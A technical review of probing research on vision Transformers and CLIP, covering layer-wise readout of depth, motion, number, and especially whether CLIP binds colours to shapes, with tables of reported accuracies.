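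Their score, AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50%. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

| Question about the two regions | DINOv2 AUC | OpenCLIP AUC | Best DINOv2 layer (of 40) | Best OpenCLIP layer (of 48) | Best DINO layer (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On perpendicular planes? | 82.1 | 71.8 | 22 | 27 | 9 |
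| Same material? | 83.5 | 78.7 | 23 | 30 | 8 |
| On the same plane? | 94.5 | 92.3 | 24 | 27 | 8 |
| Object and its shadow? | 95.8 | 94.9 | 29 | 28 | 2 |
| One object, split by something in front? | 84.4 | 81.2 | 29 | 31 | 3 |
| Is A farther away? | 99.7 | 99.2 | 30 | 32 | 7 |
| Does B support A? | 92.8 | 90.6 | 40 | 32 | 9 |

In DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, every property was easiest to read in the second half of the network. In DINO, the best layers for shadows and split objects were 2 and 3. Brightness and colour may be enough to answer many of the questions about those two properties, but that alone doesn't explain DINO's early best layers, because the other two networks had the same cues and did best much later. The exact layer numbers are also unreliable where accuracy is nearly flat over many layers, since a different set of 100 images could easily give a different best layer.

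In 2025, other researchers reported a clearer order by labelling individual neurons in ViTs by the concepts that activate them, rather than training probes. Early layers mostly had neurons for colours and textures, while later layers had more neurons for particular objects and animals. Pretraining changed the number and mix of concepts. But we can't infer from these labels where colour probes would be most accurate, because a late layer with few colour neurons may still contain colour information that a probe can read.

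The low scores for perpendicular planes may be partly due to the probe. Two planes are perpendicular when the dot product n_A · n_B of their surface normals is zero, and a linear classifier on |v_A − v_B| cannot in general compute a dot product.

CLIP had the worst depth maps in El Banani and colleagues' comparison, yet OpenCLIP scored 99.2% on depth in Zhan and colleagues' study. Zhan and colleagues used a much larger network and asked a far easier question. They asked only which of two regions was farther away, and left out pairs in which the farther region was less than 1.2 times as distant as the nearer one. The rule "lower in the picture is nearer" would answer many such questions correctly and still give a poor depth map. El Banani and colleagues found that CLIP's depth predictions seemed to follow rough rules of this kind, such as treating floor pixels as close. A probe given only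 the positions of the two regions would show how much of the 99.2% requires information about depth.

### Matching a surface from two viewpoints

If a network represents an object's shape independently of viewpoint, the same point on the object should have similar features in two photographs taken from different angles. El Banani and colleagues tested this without a trained probe, by matching each patch to the most similar patch in the other photograph. They tested four depths, so these results do show an effect of layer. The table gives the percentage of matches that landed close enough to the correct point.

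| Pretraining and change of viewpoint | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, under 30° | 79.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| DINOv2, 90–120° | 12.3 | 14.9 | 20.5 | 32.0 |
| Class labels, under 30° | 88.6 | 91.5 | 84.3 | 62.7 |
| Class labels, 90–120° | 12.1 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP, under 30° | 42.3 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 22.1 |
| CLIP, 90–120° | 10.7 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

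Of the four layers tested, the earliest worked best for large changes of viewpoint in CLIP, the third in the network trained on labels, and the last in DINOv2. Pretraining can therefore change which layer is best, even when the task and images are the same.

El Banani and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks are "not 3D consistent". The style example is a reason for caution, because their test was also a plain similarity search, and a trained linear map might find directions that stay stable between views. Still, the weakness of the features without such a map also appears in *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025), which reports that DINOv2's matches drift as the viewpoint changes, while those of a model designed for several views stay on the same points.

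### Motion and physics in video Transformers

A video Transformer works much like a ViT, but its patches extend over time as well as space. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a video Transformer that learns by predicting the representations of hidden parts of a video. Given two videos, one of which broke the laws of physics, it identified the plausible one 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, with no training on the task.

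In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where a probe can tell physically possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish, change shape or reverse its path. They trained linear probes on the average of all patch tokens at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2, which reconstructs hidden pixels. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, probe accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, then jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not show it reliably.

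To find out what changes at that depth, the researchers made 392 short videos of a rolling ball, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could read its direction reliably only after the jump. Earlier layers held some information about direction, in a form that depended on where the ball was. A probe trained on one half of the frame did poorly on the other half until about layer 8 of the 24-layer model, and then improved sharply. The model thus develops an encoding of direction that is the same across the frame about a third of the way through.

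Probes that detected shuffled frames showed a similar jump, but probes for ImageNet classes, object counts and everyday actions did not, so the jump is not a general effect of depth.

Joseph and colleagues also blocked attention between nearby patches in the layers around the jump. When they blocked it between patches close in both space and time, the share of variance in direction that a probe could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is good evidence that local attention helps produce the motion information, but all three measures are probe results, so the experiment does not show that V-JEPA 2 uses this information in its own predictions.

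### From the vision encoder into a language model

In a vision-language model, a property may become readable only in the components after the ViT. Theodoridis and colleagues followed four properties of their simulated street scenes through six such models: the presence of an object, the number of objects, whether an object was on the left or right, and the direction it faced. They placed the objects 5 to 50 metres away and rescaled accuracy so that 0% means guessing and 100% means no errors.

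The presence of a pedestrian was the easiest property to decode. Probes could decode it almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the ViT at distances up to 20 metres. Accuracy was lower at 30 metres and beyond, where a pedestrian fills only about 49 by 92 pixels of a 1920 by 1080 image.

How well probes told left from right depended on how the researchers combined the patch tokens. One task was to identify which of a truck's two blinkers was on. Probes on the average of all patch tokens scored close to zero throughout the ViT, which is unsurprising because averaging discards position. When the researchers averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and gave the probe both vectors, it reached about 85% in Ovis2.5 and 73% in Qwen3-VL at 5 metres.

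At short distances, probe accuracy on the blinker task rose from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model, even with all image tokens averaged together. These probes also read the last text token, where the model prepares its answer. Accuracy on the direction a pedestrian faced showed no such rise. At 5 metres, probes on the two separate averages could read this direction to some extent in the middle of the ViT, but linear probes could not read it well in the language model.

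Theodoridis and colleagues also added the probes' learned directions to the models' activations. Doing so could remove a pedestrian from the model's description of a scene or turn one traffic barrel into two, but it did not work for an object's orientation. Probes for the presence and number of pedestrians, trained on simulated scenes, mostly worked on real street photographs too, so they are less likely to have learned a quirk of the simulator.

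### Number in different kinds of image

A probe may count pedestrians correctly without relying on a general representation of number. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested for such a representation in the final embeddings of 46 vision networks. They compared "two" with "three" in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres.

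Within each kind of picture, they paired every image of two objects with a similar image of three and subtracted the first embedding from the second to get a difference vector Δₖ. They then measured the average cosine between each Δₖ and the mean of the other differences. A value of 1 would mean that going from two to three always moves the embedding in the same direction. To test whether different kinds of picture share that direction, they compared the mean difference from one kind with the individual differences from another.

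In every network, the direction was more consistent than chance within a single kind of picture, but between kinds this was true in only 46.9% of tests. In a ViT trained on class labels, the scores within each kind were between 0.45 and 0.59, but 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds were no better than chance. In CLIP, all 12 were better than chance, but their scores of 0.08 to 0.29 were much lower than the 0.51 to 0.74 within each kind.

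By contrast, the direction from "dog" to "horse" carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests. A horse keeps much of its shape in a sketch, but three dots look nothing like a handwritten 3. Within one kind of picture, a probe for number can also rely on a simpler property, such as the area the dots cover.

Sonthalia and colleagues then took the direction found in one kind of picture and used it to separate twos from threes in another kind. This worked better in networks whose directions were more similar across kinds of picture.

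## Does CLIP bind concepts? Lewis et al. and the probes that followed

A network binds concepts if it represents which features belong to the same object. Without binding, it has only a bag of concepts, such as red, blue, cube and sphere, which stays the same if the cube and the sphere swap colours.

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, 2024, first released in 2022) tested CLIP for binding with simple rendered scenes. CLIP did very well on pictures of one object, but on pictures of two it scored about as well as a bag-of-concepts model would. Later probes found that CLIP's image embedding, the single vector it computes for a picture, does contain the pairing of colours and shapes. But CLIP makes little use of this pairing when it compares images with text, and the pairing does not seem to follow a rule that extends to new combinations.

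### Three datasets, five answers

Lewis and colleagues rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, which gives 24 combinations of colour and shape. Images in the single-object dataset show one of these objects, and those in the two-object dataset show two that differ in both shape and colour. Images in the relational dataset also show two objects, but the label gives their arrangement, such as "cube behind sphere".

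CLIP chooses among five phrases for each image. It computes one vector for the image and one for each phrase, then picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. In the single-object dataset, the four wrong phrases are random combinations of colour and shape.

The wrong phrases are harder to rule out in the other two datasets. In one, a picture might show a red cube and a yellow sphere, with "red cube" as the correct answer. Two of the wrong answers swap features between the objects ("red sphere" and "yellow cube"), and the other two are random, such as "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". In the other, if the correct answer is "cube behind sphere", the wrong ones are "sphere behind cube", "cube in front of sphere" and two phrases that replace one of the shapes with a cylinder.

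To test new combinations, the researchers used 14 of the 24 colour-shape pairs for training, 2 for validation (choosing the best version of each trained model) and 8 for the final test. The test pairs are the green, purple, red and cyan cubes and the blue, grey, yellow and brown cylinders. Every colour and shape occurs in training, but never in these pairings. For relations, the test covers one arrangement, a cylinder in front of a cube, which the labels can also describe as a cube behind a cylinder.

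### Eight ways to make a phrase vector

The image network was CLIP's ViT-L/14, a ViT-Large with patches 14 pixels wide. Lewis and colleagues compared eight ways of producing the phrase vectors to match against its output. Frozen CLIP uses CLIP's text network unchanged. The finetuned version adjusts all 429 million parameters of the image and text networks. Compositional soft prompting (CSP) adjusts only the input vectors for the eight colours and three shapes, 8,448 numbers in all.

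The other five replace CLIP's text network with an explicit rule for combining word vectors, and learn those vectors while the image embeddings stay frozen. If the text network were the only obstacle to binding, one of these rules might get around it. With a for the colour's vector and n for the shape's, the rules are:

Additive: a + n

Multiplicative: a ⊙ n, which multiplies the two vectors number by number

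Convolution: a ⊛ n, whose k-th number is the sum over j of aⱼ × n₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎, with positions wrapping around at the end

Type-logical: An, where each colour has a matrix A in place of a vector

Role-filler: (a ⊛ r₁) + (n ⊛ r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are learned vectors for the roles "adjective" and "noun"

These rules differ in what they could achieve even with a perfect image embedding. Under the additive rule, the score of a phrase for an image i is i·a + i·n. For any image at all, it follows that

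score(red cube) + score(blue sphere) = score(red sphere) + score(blue cube)

Under the additive rule, if "red cube" scores higher than both swapped phrases ("blue cube" and "red sphere"), "blue sphere" must score lower than both. The rule can therefore be right for at most one of the two objects in a picture, apart from a small effect of rescaling the vectors to equal length. The role-filler rule has the same limit here. A colour is always the adjective and a shape always the noun, so binding each word to its role just replaces its fixed vector with another.

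The type-logical rule does not have this limit, because with one matrix per colour and only three shapes, it can give all 24 phrases unrelated vectors. This makes it equivalent to a linear probe with a separate row of weights for each combination.

### The results

The table gives accuracy in percent. "New" means the combinations or arrangement kept for the final test.

| Text model | One object, new | Two objects, training | Two objects, new | Relations, training | Relations, new |
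|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 92.4 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Finetuned CLIP | 78.5 | 86.9 | 0.25 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| CSP | 88.7 | 37.6 | 11.2 | 30.4 | 0.03 |
| Additive | 85.2 | 32.5 | 21.4 | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| Multiplicative | 5.4 | 86.7 | 0.13 | 25.7 | 25.8 |
| Convolution | 4.1 | 46.3 | 0.28 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Type-logical | 0.9 | 99.4 | 0.08 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Role-filler | 80.6 | 25.2 | 20.4 | 25.2 | 22.8 |

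(The paper's text swaps the one-object figures for the additive and role-filler models. These are from its table.)

Frozen CLIP did best on single objects and on new pairs of objects, although its score on the new pairs was a poor 31.4%. No text model solved the two-object task for new combinations, and the ones that did well on the training combinations did worst on the new ones.

The results were similar for BLIP, another vision-language model. Its larger version scored 97.5% on new single objects and 40.6% on new pairs.

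### What a bag of concepts would score

Blind guessing among five phrases gives 20%, so 31.4% might look like weak evidence of binding. But a bag of concepts is enough to rule out some of the answers. Suppose a program knows exactly which colours and shapes are in the picture, but not how they are paired, and gives a phrase one point for each word that fits. For the red cube and yellow sphere, it would score the five phrases like this:

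| Phrase | Colour present | Shape present | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red sphere (swapped) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| yellow cube (swapped) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue sphere (random) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| red cylinder (random) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The program discards the two random phrases and guesses among the other three, so it is right one time in three. Frozen CLIP is right slightly less often, 31.4% of the time. Its mistakes are also consistent with choosing swapped phrases, which always have exactly one word wrong. Only the colour was wrong in 53.1% of its mistakes, only the shape in 45.4%, and both in 1.5%.

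The calculation is only an illustration, because CLIP's scores are never exactly tied. If CLIP scores "green cube" slightly higher than "brown cube" for reasons unrelated to the picture, it will make the same mistake every time the two compete. This may be why frozen CLIP scored only 7.2% on the validation split, well below random guessing. That split has only two labels, brown cube and green cylinder, so its 20,000 examples repeat the same two questions.

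Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the swapped phrases directly in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*. They added cones to the benchmark and ran the two-object task with and without swapped phrases. On the new combinations, frozen CLIP scored 69.5% when the wrong answers were two random phrases, and 34.3% when they added two swapped ones. On the combinations they used for finetuning, the same change lowered its score from 85.3% to 21.6%. One in three is therefore a fair guide to what CLIP can score without binding, but the exact score depends on the wrong answers.

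### How finetuning led to 0.25%

A model that had learned nothing about the new combinations should still score around 20%. Finetuned CLIP scored 0.25%, so it must have systematically chosen wrong phrases over the correct ones, and the benchmark's design suggests how.

A test picture might show a red cube and a grey cylinder, both new combinations. Swapping the colours gives "grey cube" and "red cylinder", which were both correct answers during training. "Red cube" and "grey cylinder" could occur in training only as wrong answers, so finetuning rewarded the model for giving low scores to phrases that would be correct at test time.

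Pearson and colleagues, who include Lewis, suggest this explanation themselves. When they finetuned CLIP on correct phrases only, it scored 23.4% on new combinations, with swapped phrases among the answer choices. That is far above 0.25%, though the two benchmarks are not identical. The same model reached 75.4% on its training combinations. Removing the wrong phrases from training therefore prevented the collapse but did not produce binding that generalizes.

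The task is not too hard for a neural network. ViLT scored 83.5% on the new combinations after finetuning. It processes image patches and words together in one Transformer, so it does not have to compress the picture into a single vector first.

### The 0% on relations

Frozen CLIP's score of 0% on the new arrangement is weak evidence, though it looks like the most damaging result in the paper. Every test image shows a cylinder in front of a cube. CLIP never chose a phrase with the wrong shapes. Exactly half of its errors reversed the order of the objects and half reversed the relation, so all of them describe the same false arrangement, a cube in front of a cylinder.

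We would expect an exact split if CLIP chose the same phrase, for instance "cylinder behind cube", for every picture. That phrase reverses the relation when the correct answer is "cylinder in front of cube", and the order when it is "cube behind cylinder". This preference alone could therefore produce the whole result. Frozen CLIP scored 26.8% on the 20 training arrangements, which it had not trained on either.

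The additive, multiplicative and convolution models scored about 25% because they produce the same vector for "cube behind sphere" and "sphere behind cube". The order of the words doesn't affect a sum or a product. If such a model picks the right relation half the time and then chooses at random between two identical vectors, it is right a quarter of the time.

### Where the binding could go missing

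Lewis and colleagues concluded that their results point to "major limitations in the way CLIP represents the visual world". Their experiment can't establish this, because it isn't a layer-by-layer probe. It compares phrase vectors with CLIP's final image embedding and measures only whether the match is right. A low score could have any of three causes:

- The image network never pairs colours with shapes.
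- The patch tokens contain the pairing, but it is lost from the final embedding, which CLIP computes from the CLS token.
- The final embedding contains the pairing, but the phrase vectors do not line up with it.

One of the paper's results points to the last of these. The type-logical model, which works like a linear probe on frozen image embeddings, reached 99.4% accuracy on the training combinations. These include cubes and spheres in both blue and yellow, so the same four concepts can occur in two pairings that need different answers. A pure bag of concepts could not support such a high score unless the model had memorized individual images, which is possible because accuracy was measured on the training images.

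### Probing images and text separately

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested the image and text embeddings separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour. The probe for cubes, for example, takes the embedding of a scene with a cube and another object, and has to predict the cube's colour rather than the other object's.

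They used three sets of two-object scenes. One uses the three shapes and eight colours from Lewis's benchmark. The other two, PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE, contain realistic renderings of animals in unnatural colours or materials. In PUG:SPAR, the colour or material depends on whether the animal is on the left or right, so a probe might succeed by locating the animal. They built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut.

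They also repeated the usual test of CLIP with one change, which was to have it choose between two full captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube". They objected to Lewis et al.'s one-object phrases because CLIP learns to match a picture with a caption for the whole picture. If the picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, they argue, "yellow cube" could match it better than "yellow sphere" because it mentions something from both objects.

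The table gives percent accuracy on test scenes. The second column is the accuracy the probe would get from a bag of concepts, where it would have to guess between the colours in the scene. For the shapes, this is 56% rather than 50% because both objects have the same colour in one scene out of eight.

| Scenes | Guessing between colours present | Probe on image embedding | Probe on text embedding | CLIP choosing between two captions |
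|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 56 | 96 | 100 | 58 |
| PUG:SPAR | 50 | 99 | 99 | 53 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 50 |

CLIP still does little better than chance on the fairer test in the last column, which confirms Lewis and colleagues' main observation. The probe results rule out the explanation that the image embedding is a pure bag of concepts.

As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained image and text networks from scratch to report which colours were present, with no reward for linking colours to objects. Probes on these networks reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The image score is well below CLIP's 96%, but the contrast is less clear for text. The text score suggests that a network can carry a good deal of binding information even when its training doesn't require any.

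When they then increased the number of objects to ten, image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while text probes stayed above 80%. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect one red sphere among many green spheres and red cubes, so neither color nor shape alone was enough to identify it. The classifier was more than 80% accurate with up to 35 objects in the picture, but these scores are imprecise because there were only 100 test images for each number of objects.

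### A linear map between text and images

If both embeddings contain the pairing, the fault should lie in how CLIP compares them. CLIP's score for an image vector i and a text vector t is iᵀt. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced it with

iᵀAt

where A is a learned matrix of 768 by 768 numbers, and left both of CLIP's networks frozen. They trained A on correct captions and captions with swapped features. Accuracy in choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on the shapes, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. A map this simple can rearrange information, but it can't recover anything that the embeddings lack.

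Applying a matrix trained on captions of everyday photographs to a smaller CLIP raised accuracy on a benchmark of swapped captions from 62% to 74%, but lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. The matrix seems to give more weight to binding and less to object class.

The researchers also tested their method on Lewis's split, where it scored 1.29% on new combinations. When they reshuffled the data so that every combination of colour and shape appeared in training, it scored 94.3%. Their main experiments also include every combination in training. A test scene might show a brown cube with a red cylinder for the first time, but the probe has already been trained on brown cubes next to other things. Their results therefore show that the embedding contains the pairing for familiar objects, but leave open whether it represents an unfamiliar object in a predictable way. The 1.29%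 doesn't settle this either, because training with swapped captions may have penalized the new combinations, as Lewis's finetuning did.

### How much the CLS token loses

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in bits of information and compared the CLS token with the patch tokens. Let O be a list that gives, for every possible object, whether it is in the scene, and let Z be the network's representation of the scene. Their measure is

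I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation Z is known. They estimate H(O | Z) by training probes to predict O from Z. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the true H(O | Z), so a weak probe makes the binding information look smaller than it is. They therefore tried linear, quadratic and attention probes as well as deeper networks.

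In their multi-object scenes, the CLS token held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch tokens held almost all of it. Most of what the CLS token held was encoded quadratically, so a probe has to multiply pairs of the token's values to read it.

Koishigarina and colleagues got 96% from a linear probe, but on a different task. Naming the colour of one of two objects takes much less information than listing every object in a scene where several share features or hide one another. Their image probes also got worse as the number of objects grew. Some binding therefore seems to be lost between the patch tokens and the final vector, but in simple scenes like Lewis's, enough remains for a linear probe to recover which colour goes with which object.

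### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, a paper at ICML 2026, explain how CLIP can have binding in its embeddings and still score images like a bag of concepts. They propose that the embedding of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object:

f(scene) ≈ u(object 1) + u(object 2)

To estimate an object's vector, they averaged the embeddings of all scenes containing that object in a given position. They then checked how much of the variation between scenes such sums explain, and compared this with sums of separate colour and animal vectors, which are a bag of concepts. These are the results on PUG:SPARE for images and on generated two-object captions for text, with untrained networks as a baseline:

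| Embedding | Sum of objects | Sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 84% | 71% |
| CLIP, text | 92% | 84% |
| Untrained network, images | 53% | 34% |
| Untrained network, text | 69% | 56% |

To see what the difference between the columns means for binding, write the vector of a red cube as

u(red cube) = v(red) + v(cube) + e(red cube)

where e is whatever is specific to the combination. If every e were zero, a red cube plus a blue sphere would give exactly the same sum as a blue cube plus a red sphere. The two scenes differ only by

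e(red cube) + e(blue sphere) − e(blue cube) − e(red sphere)

In CLIP, these combination-specific parts are small compared with the concept parts. Cosine similarity doesn't reweight directions, so the concept parts dominate it. A trained probe can discard them and use the combination-specific parts, much as a trained map could recover the artistic style that plain similarity missed.

Uselis and colleagues tested this by subtracting parts of the embedding and training new probes on the remainder. Their object probe must score every object in the scene above every absent object, which is much stricter than identifying one colour.

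| Image embedding | Concepts recognized | Objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 94% | 96% |
| CLIP, concept vectors subtracted | 5% | 85% |
| CLIP, object vectors subtracted | 2% | 1% |
| CLIP, vectors of the wrong objects subtracted | 86% | 92% |
| Untrained network, unchanged | 76% | 71% |

Probes could still identify most objects from what remained after the concept vectors were removed. The last row is a reason for caution about probe results like these, because a probe on an untrained network recognized the objects in 71% of scenes. CLIP's training therefore can't explain the whole 96%. Koishigarina and colleagues had not tested their colour probes on an untrained network. They used one only in the search for a red sphere, where it did no better than chance.

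Uselis and colleagues also used the sums to edit scene embeddings, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. For pictures of shapes, the nearest real embedding was almost always that of the intended new scene, but the rate fell to 38% when the two objects in the scene shared a colour or shape. The test shows that object vectors can be combined to approximate a scene's embedding well, but not that CLIP uses them when it compares a picture with a caption.

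### New combinations

The remaining question is how CLIP combines "red" and "cube" into the vector for a red cube. If it followed a simple rule, one could predict that vector from the embeddings of enough other objects. Uselis and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from only a list of the colours and shapes in it. They trained the network on between 10% and 90% of the possible objects and tested it on scenes made entirely of the others. To read the predicted embeddings, they used probes trained on real ones.

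In the best case, the predicted image embeddings had the right concepts in 97% of scenes but the right objects in only 17%. The figures were 100% and 21% for text, and 100% and 10% for DINOv2, which trains without captions. Two other predictors, both based on decision trees, did no better on objects. Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's binding is "high-complexity", meaning that it comes close to having a separate entry for each object. If CLIP's image and text networks each memorize their own entries, nothing would make their embeddings match for a combination that neither has learned. This could explain why they fail to match.

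The prediction failure is well supported, but this last step is a conjecture, because the researchers never simplified CLIP's binding to see whether the match improved. Their measure of complexity also depends on the predictors they tried, as they acknowledge.

They show that the failure isn't inevitable. They trained pairs of Transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes written as token sequences, using a loss like CLIP's. With enough objects in training, these models recognized new combinations almost perfectly. They needed to see about half of the objects when there were 400 possible ones, and about 30% to 40% when there were 2,500 or more. A rule that multiplies concept vectors together predicted the embeddings of the successful models well, but not those of CLIP and DINOv2. The result also held for simple images of coloured squares with coloured borders. But the training included queries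 for exact objects and wrong answers with swapped features, which teach binding much more directly than captions from the web do.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no amount of training could make CLIP bind attributes to objects. They offer a proof that no CLIP-like embedding space scored by cosine similarity can represent both the basic content of images and the binding of attributes. It first requires the embedding of a two-object image to be as similar as possible to the embeddings of its two objects and as dissimilar as possible to all others, which forces it to be a sum of those two embeddings.

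This is a stricter requirement than answering correctly. To choose the right phrase, a model only has to score it higher than the wrong ones. With 24 objects and 768 dimensions, for instance, a model could give each object its own direction, represent a scene as the sum of its objects, and represent "red" as the sum of all red objects. Cosine similarity would then rank both the right objects and the right colours first. This scheme would be useless for a new object, but it shows that the geometry doesn't rule out binding. The models that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch handled new objects as well.

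### Which of Lewis et al.'s conclusions survive

The finding that CLIP matches images and text largely as bags of concepts has held up. It doesn't depend on the one-object phrases, and it isn't explained by a scoring problem that affects some other tests. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) studied tests with two images and two captions, in which each image must match its own caption and each caption its own image. It found that many failures come from comparing scores between images, because one image may be closer to both captions. Correcting for this raised a small CLIP from 12.0% to 35.7% on pairs with swapped colours. But the correction doesn't change which of the two captions each image matches best, so it wouldn't affect results on Lewis's benchmark, where CLIP only chooses among phrases for one image.

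The same study suggests the finding shouldn't be extended to every model of this type. SigLIP-SO400M, a later network that also compares one image vector with one text vector, chose the right caption for both images in 67.3% of the colour pairs, compared with 35.7% for the small CLIP and 25% for guessing.

Lewis and colleagues' broader claim that CLIP's image embeddings behave like a bag of concepts is accurate when CLIP compares them with text, but it doesn't describe what the embeddings contain. Their conclusion that CLIP fails to generalize to new combinations holds in a weaker form. The 0.25% exaggerates the failure, but the later results from positive-only finetuning and from predicting embeddings still support the conclusion.

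Their conclusion about relations is the least settled. The original test of new arrangements used only "front" and "behind", which Pearson and colleagues dropped from the benchmark because even people often find it hard to tell which shape is further forward. With only "left" and "right", frozen CLIP scored 23.8% on new arrangements, little better than the 20% expected from guessing. Part of the problem is that CLIP's text encoder gives "cube left sphere" and "sphere left cube" nearly the same vector. Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map raised accuracy on a benchmark of spatial relations in photographs from 31% to 54% when they trained it on spatial examples, but accuracy stayed at 31% when they trained the map to bind colours and other attributes.

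## Pairwise probes on photographs: which patches belong to one object

An object in a photograph usually covers many patches, so a network that links colours with shapes also has to work out which patches go together. A pairwise probe tests for this by taking two patch tokens from the same layer and predicting whether the patches lie on the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, found that such a probe on DINOv2 was right for 90.2% of pairs, and concluded that object binding emerges during pretraining without anyone building it in. Studies from 2026 support the narrower claim that ViTs encode which patches belong together, even when two objects have the same category, but that much of what the probe detects is whether patches are close together or show the same class of thing.

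Li and colleagues call this ability binding, but it differs from the pairing of colours and shapes that Lewis et al. looked for in CLIP's final embedding. Huang and colleagues, who include Li, treat the two as separate questions because a network could represent which patches belong together without representing which features do.

### Four ways to compare two patches

Write x and y for the two patch tokens, and σ for the function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues compared these probes:

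| Probe | Formula | What it would suggest if it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(wᵀx + wᵀy + b) | Each patch gives away the answer by itself, with no comparison |
| Diagonal quadratic | σ(Σ wᵢxᵢyᵢ + b) | The signal sits in particular numbers of the token |
| Full quadratic | σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b) | The signal is spread over combinations of numbers |
| Pointwise | pᵀq, with p = softmax(Wx + b) and q = softmax(Wy + b) | Each token holds a label, and comparing labels is enough |

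In the full quadratic probe, W₁ reduces each token from 1,024 numbers (in DINOv2-Large) to a much smaller set. W₂ is the same matrix with the signs of some rows flipped, so similarity along those rows lowers the score instead of raising it.

The pointwise probe labels each patch separately, and pᵀq is the probability that two patches get the same label. The labels can be classes, such as "car", or individual objects, such as "the first car". If class labels worked best, the network might be unable to distinguish one car from another.

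To see why the linear probe fails, suppose one number in each patch's token is +1 if the patch shows a cat and −1 if it shows the dog beside it.

| Pair | Same object? | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and cat | Yes | +2 | +1 |
| Dog and dog | Yes | −2 | +1 |
| Cat and dog | No | 0 | −1 |

A linear probe can rescale and shift the sum, but the "different" pair always stays midway between the two kinds of "same" pair. Any threshold that accepts the cat pair and rejects the mixed pair also rejects the dog pair. With the product, every threshold between −1 and +1 classifies all three pairs correctly.

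Adding more numbers to the token doesn't help. Take two patches x and x′ on one object and two patches y and y′ on another. For any linear score s,

s(x, y) + s(x′, y′) = s(x, x′) + s(y, y′)

because both sides add up the same four tokens. The two "different" pairs therefore always have the same total score as the two "same" pairs. The additive rule for combining "red" and "cube" in Lewis et al.'s benchmark had the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues could use a linear classifier on pairs of regions because they gave it the absolute difference between the two vectors, which is already a comparison.

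The full quadratic probe also covers cases that the diagonal one misses. If the object signal is the sum of the token's first two numbers, the useful product is

(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁

and the diagonal probe has no access to the last two terms.

A head's query-key score for two tokens has the same mathematical form, xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The next layer's attention could therefore use a quadratic signal directly, which is why Li and colleagues expected one.

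### Accuracy on ADE20K

The photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset in which annotators outlined the objects. At 518 by 518 pixels, each photograph gives a 37 by 37 grid of patches. In every pass over the data, Li and colleagues randomly drew 64 patches per image and trained the probes on the pairs among them. Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

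In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onward. The diagonal probe clearly beat the linear one. Both have one weight per number in the token, so the advantage comes from multiplying the two tokens together, not from extra capacity. Class probes did worse than the full quadratic probe, even when trained directly on the same-or-different question. The tokens therefore hold information beyond class, though it could be position as easily as identity.

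The table gives the full quadratic probe's best result for each network. Depth runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Network | Best accuracy | Share of the baseline's errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
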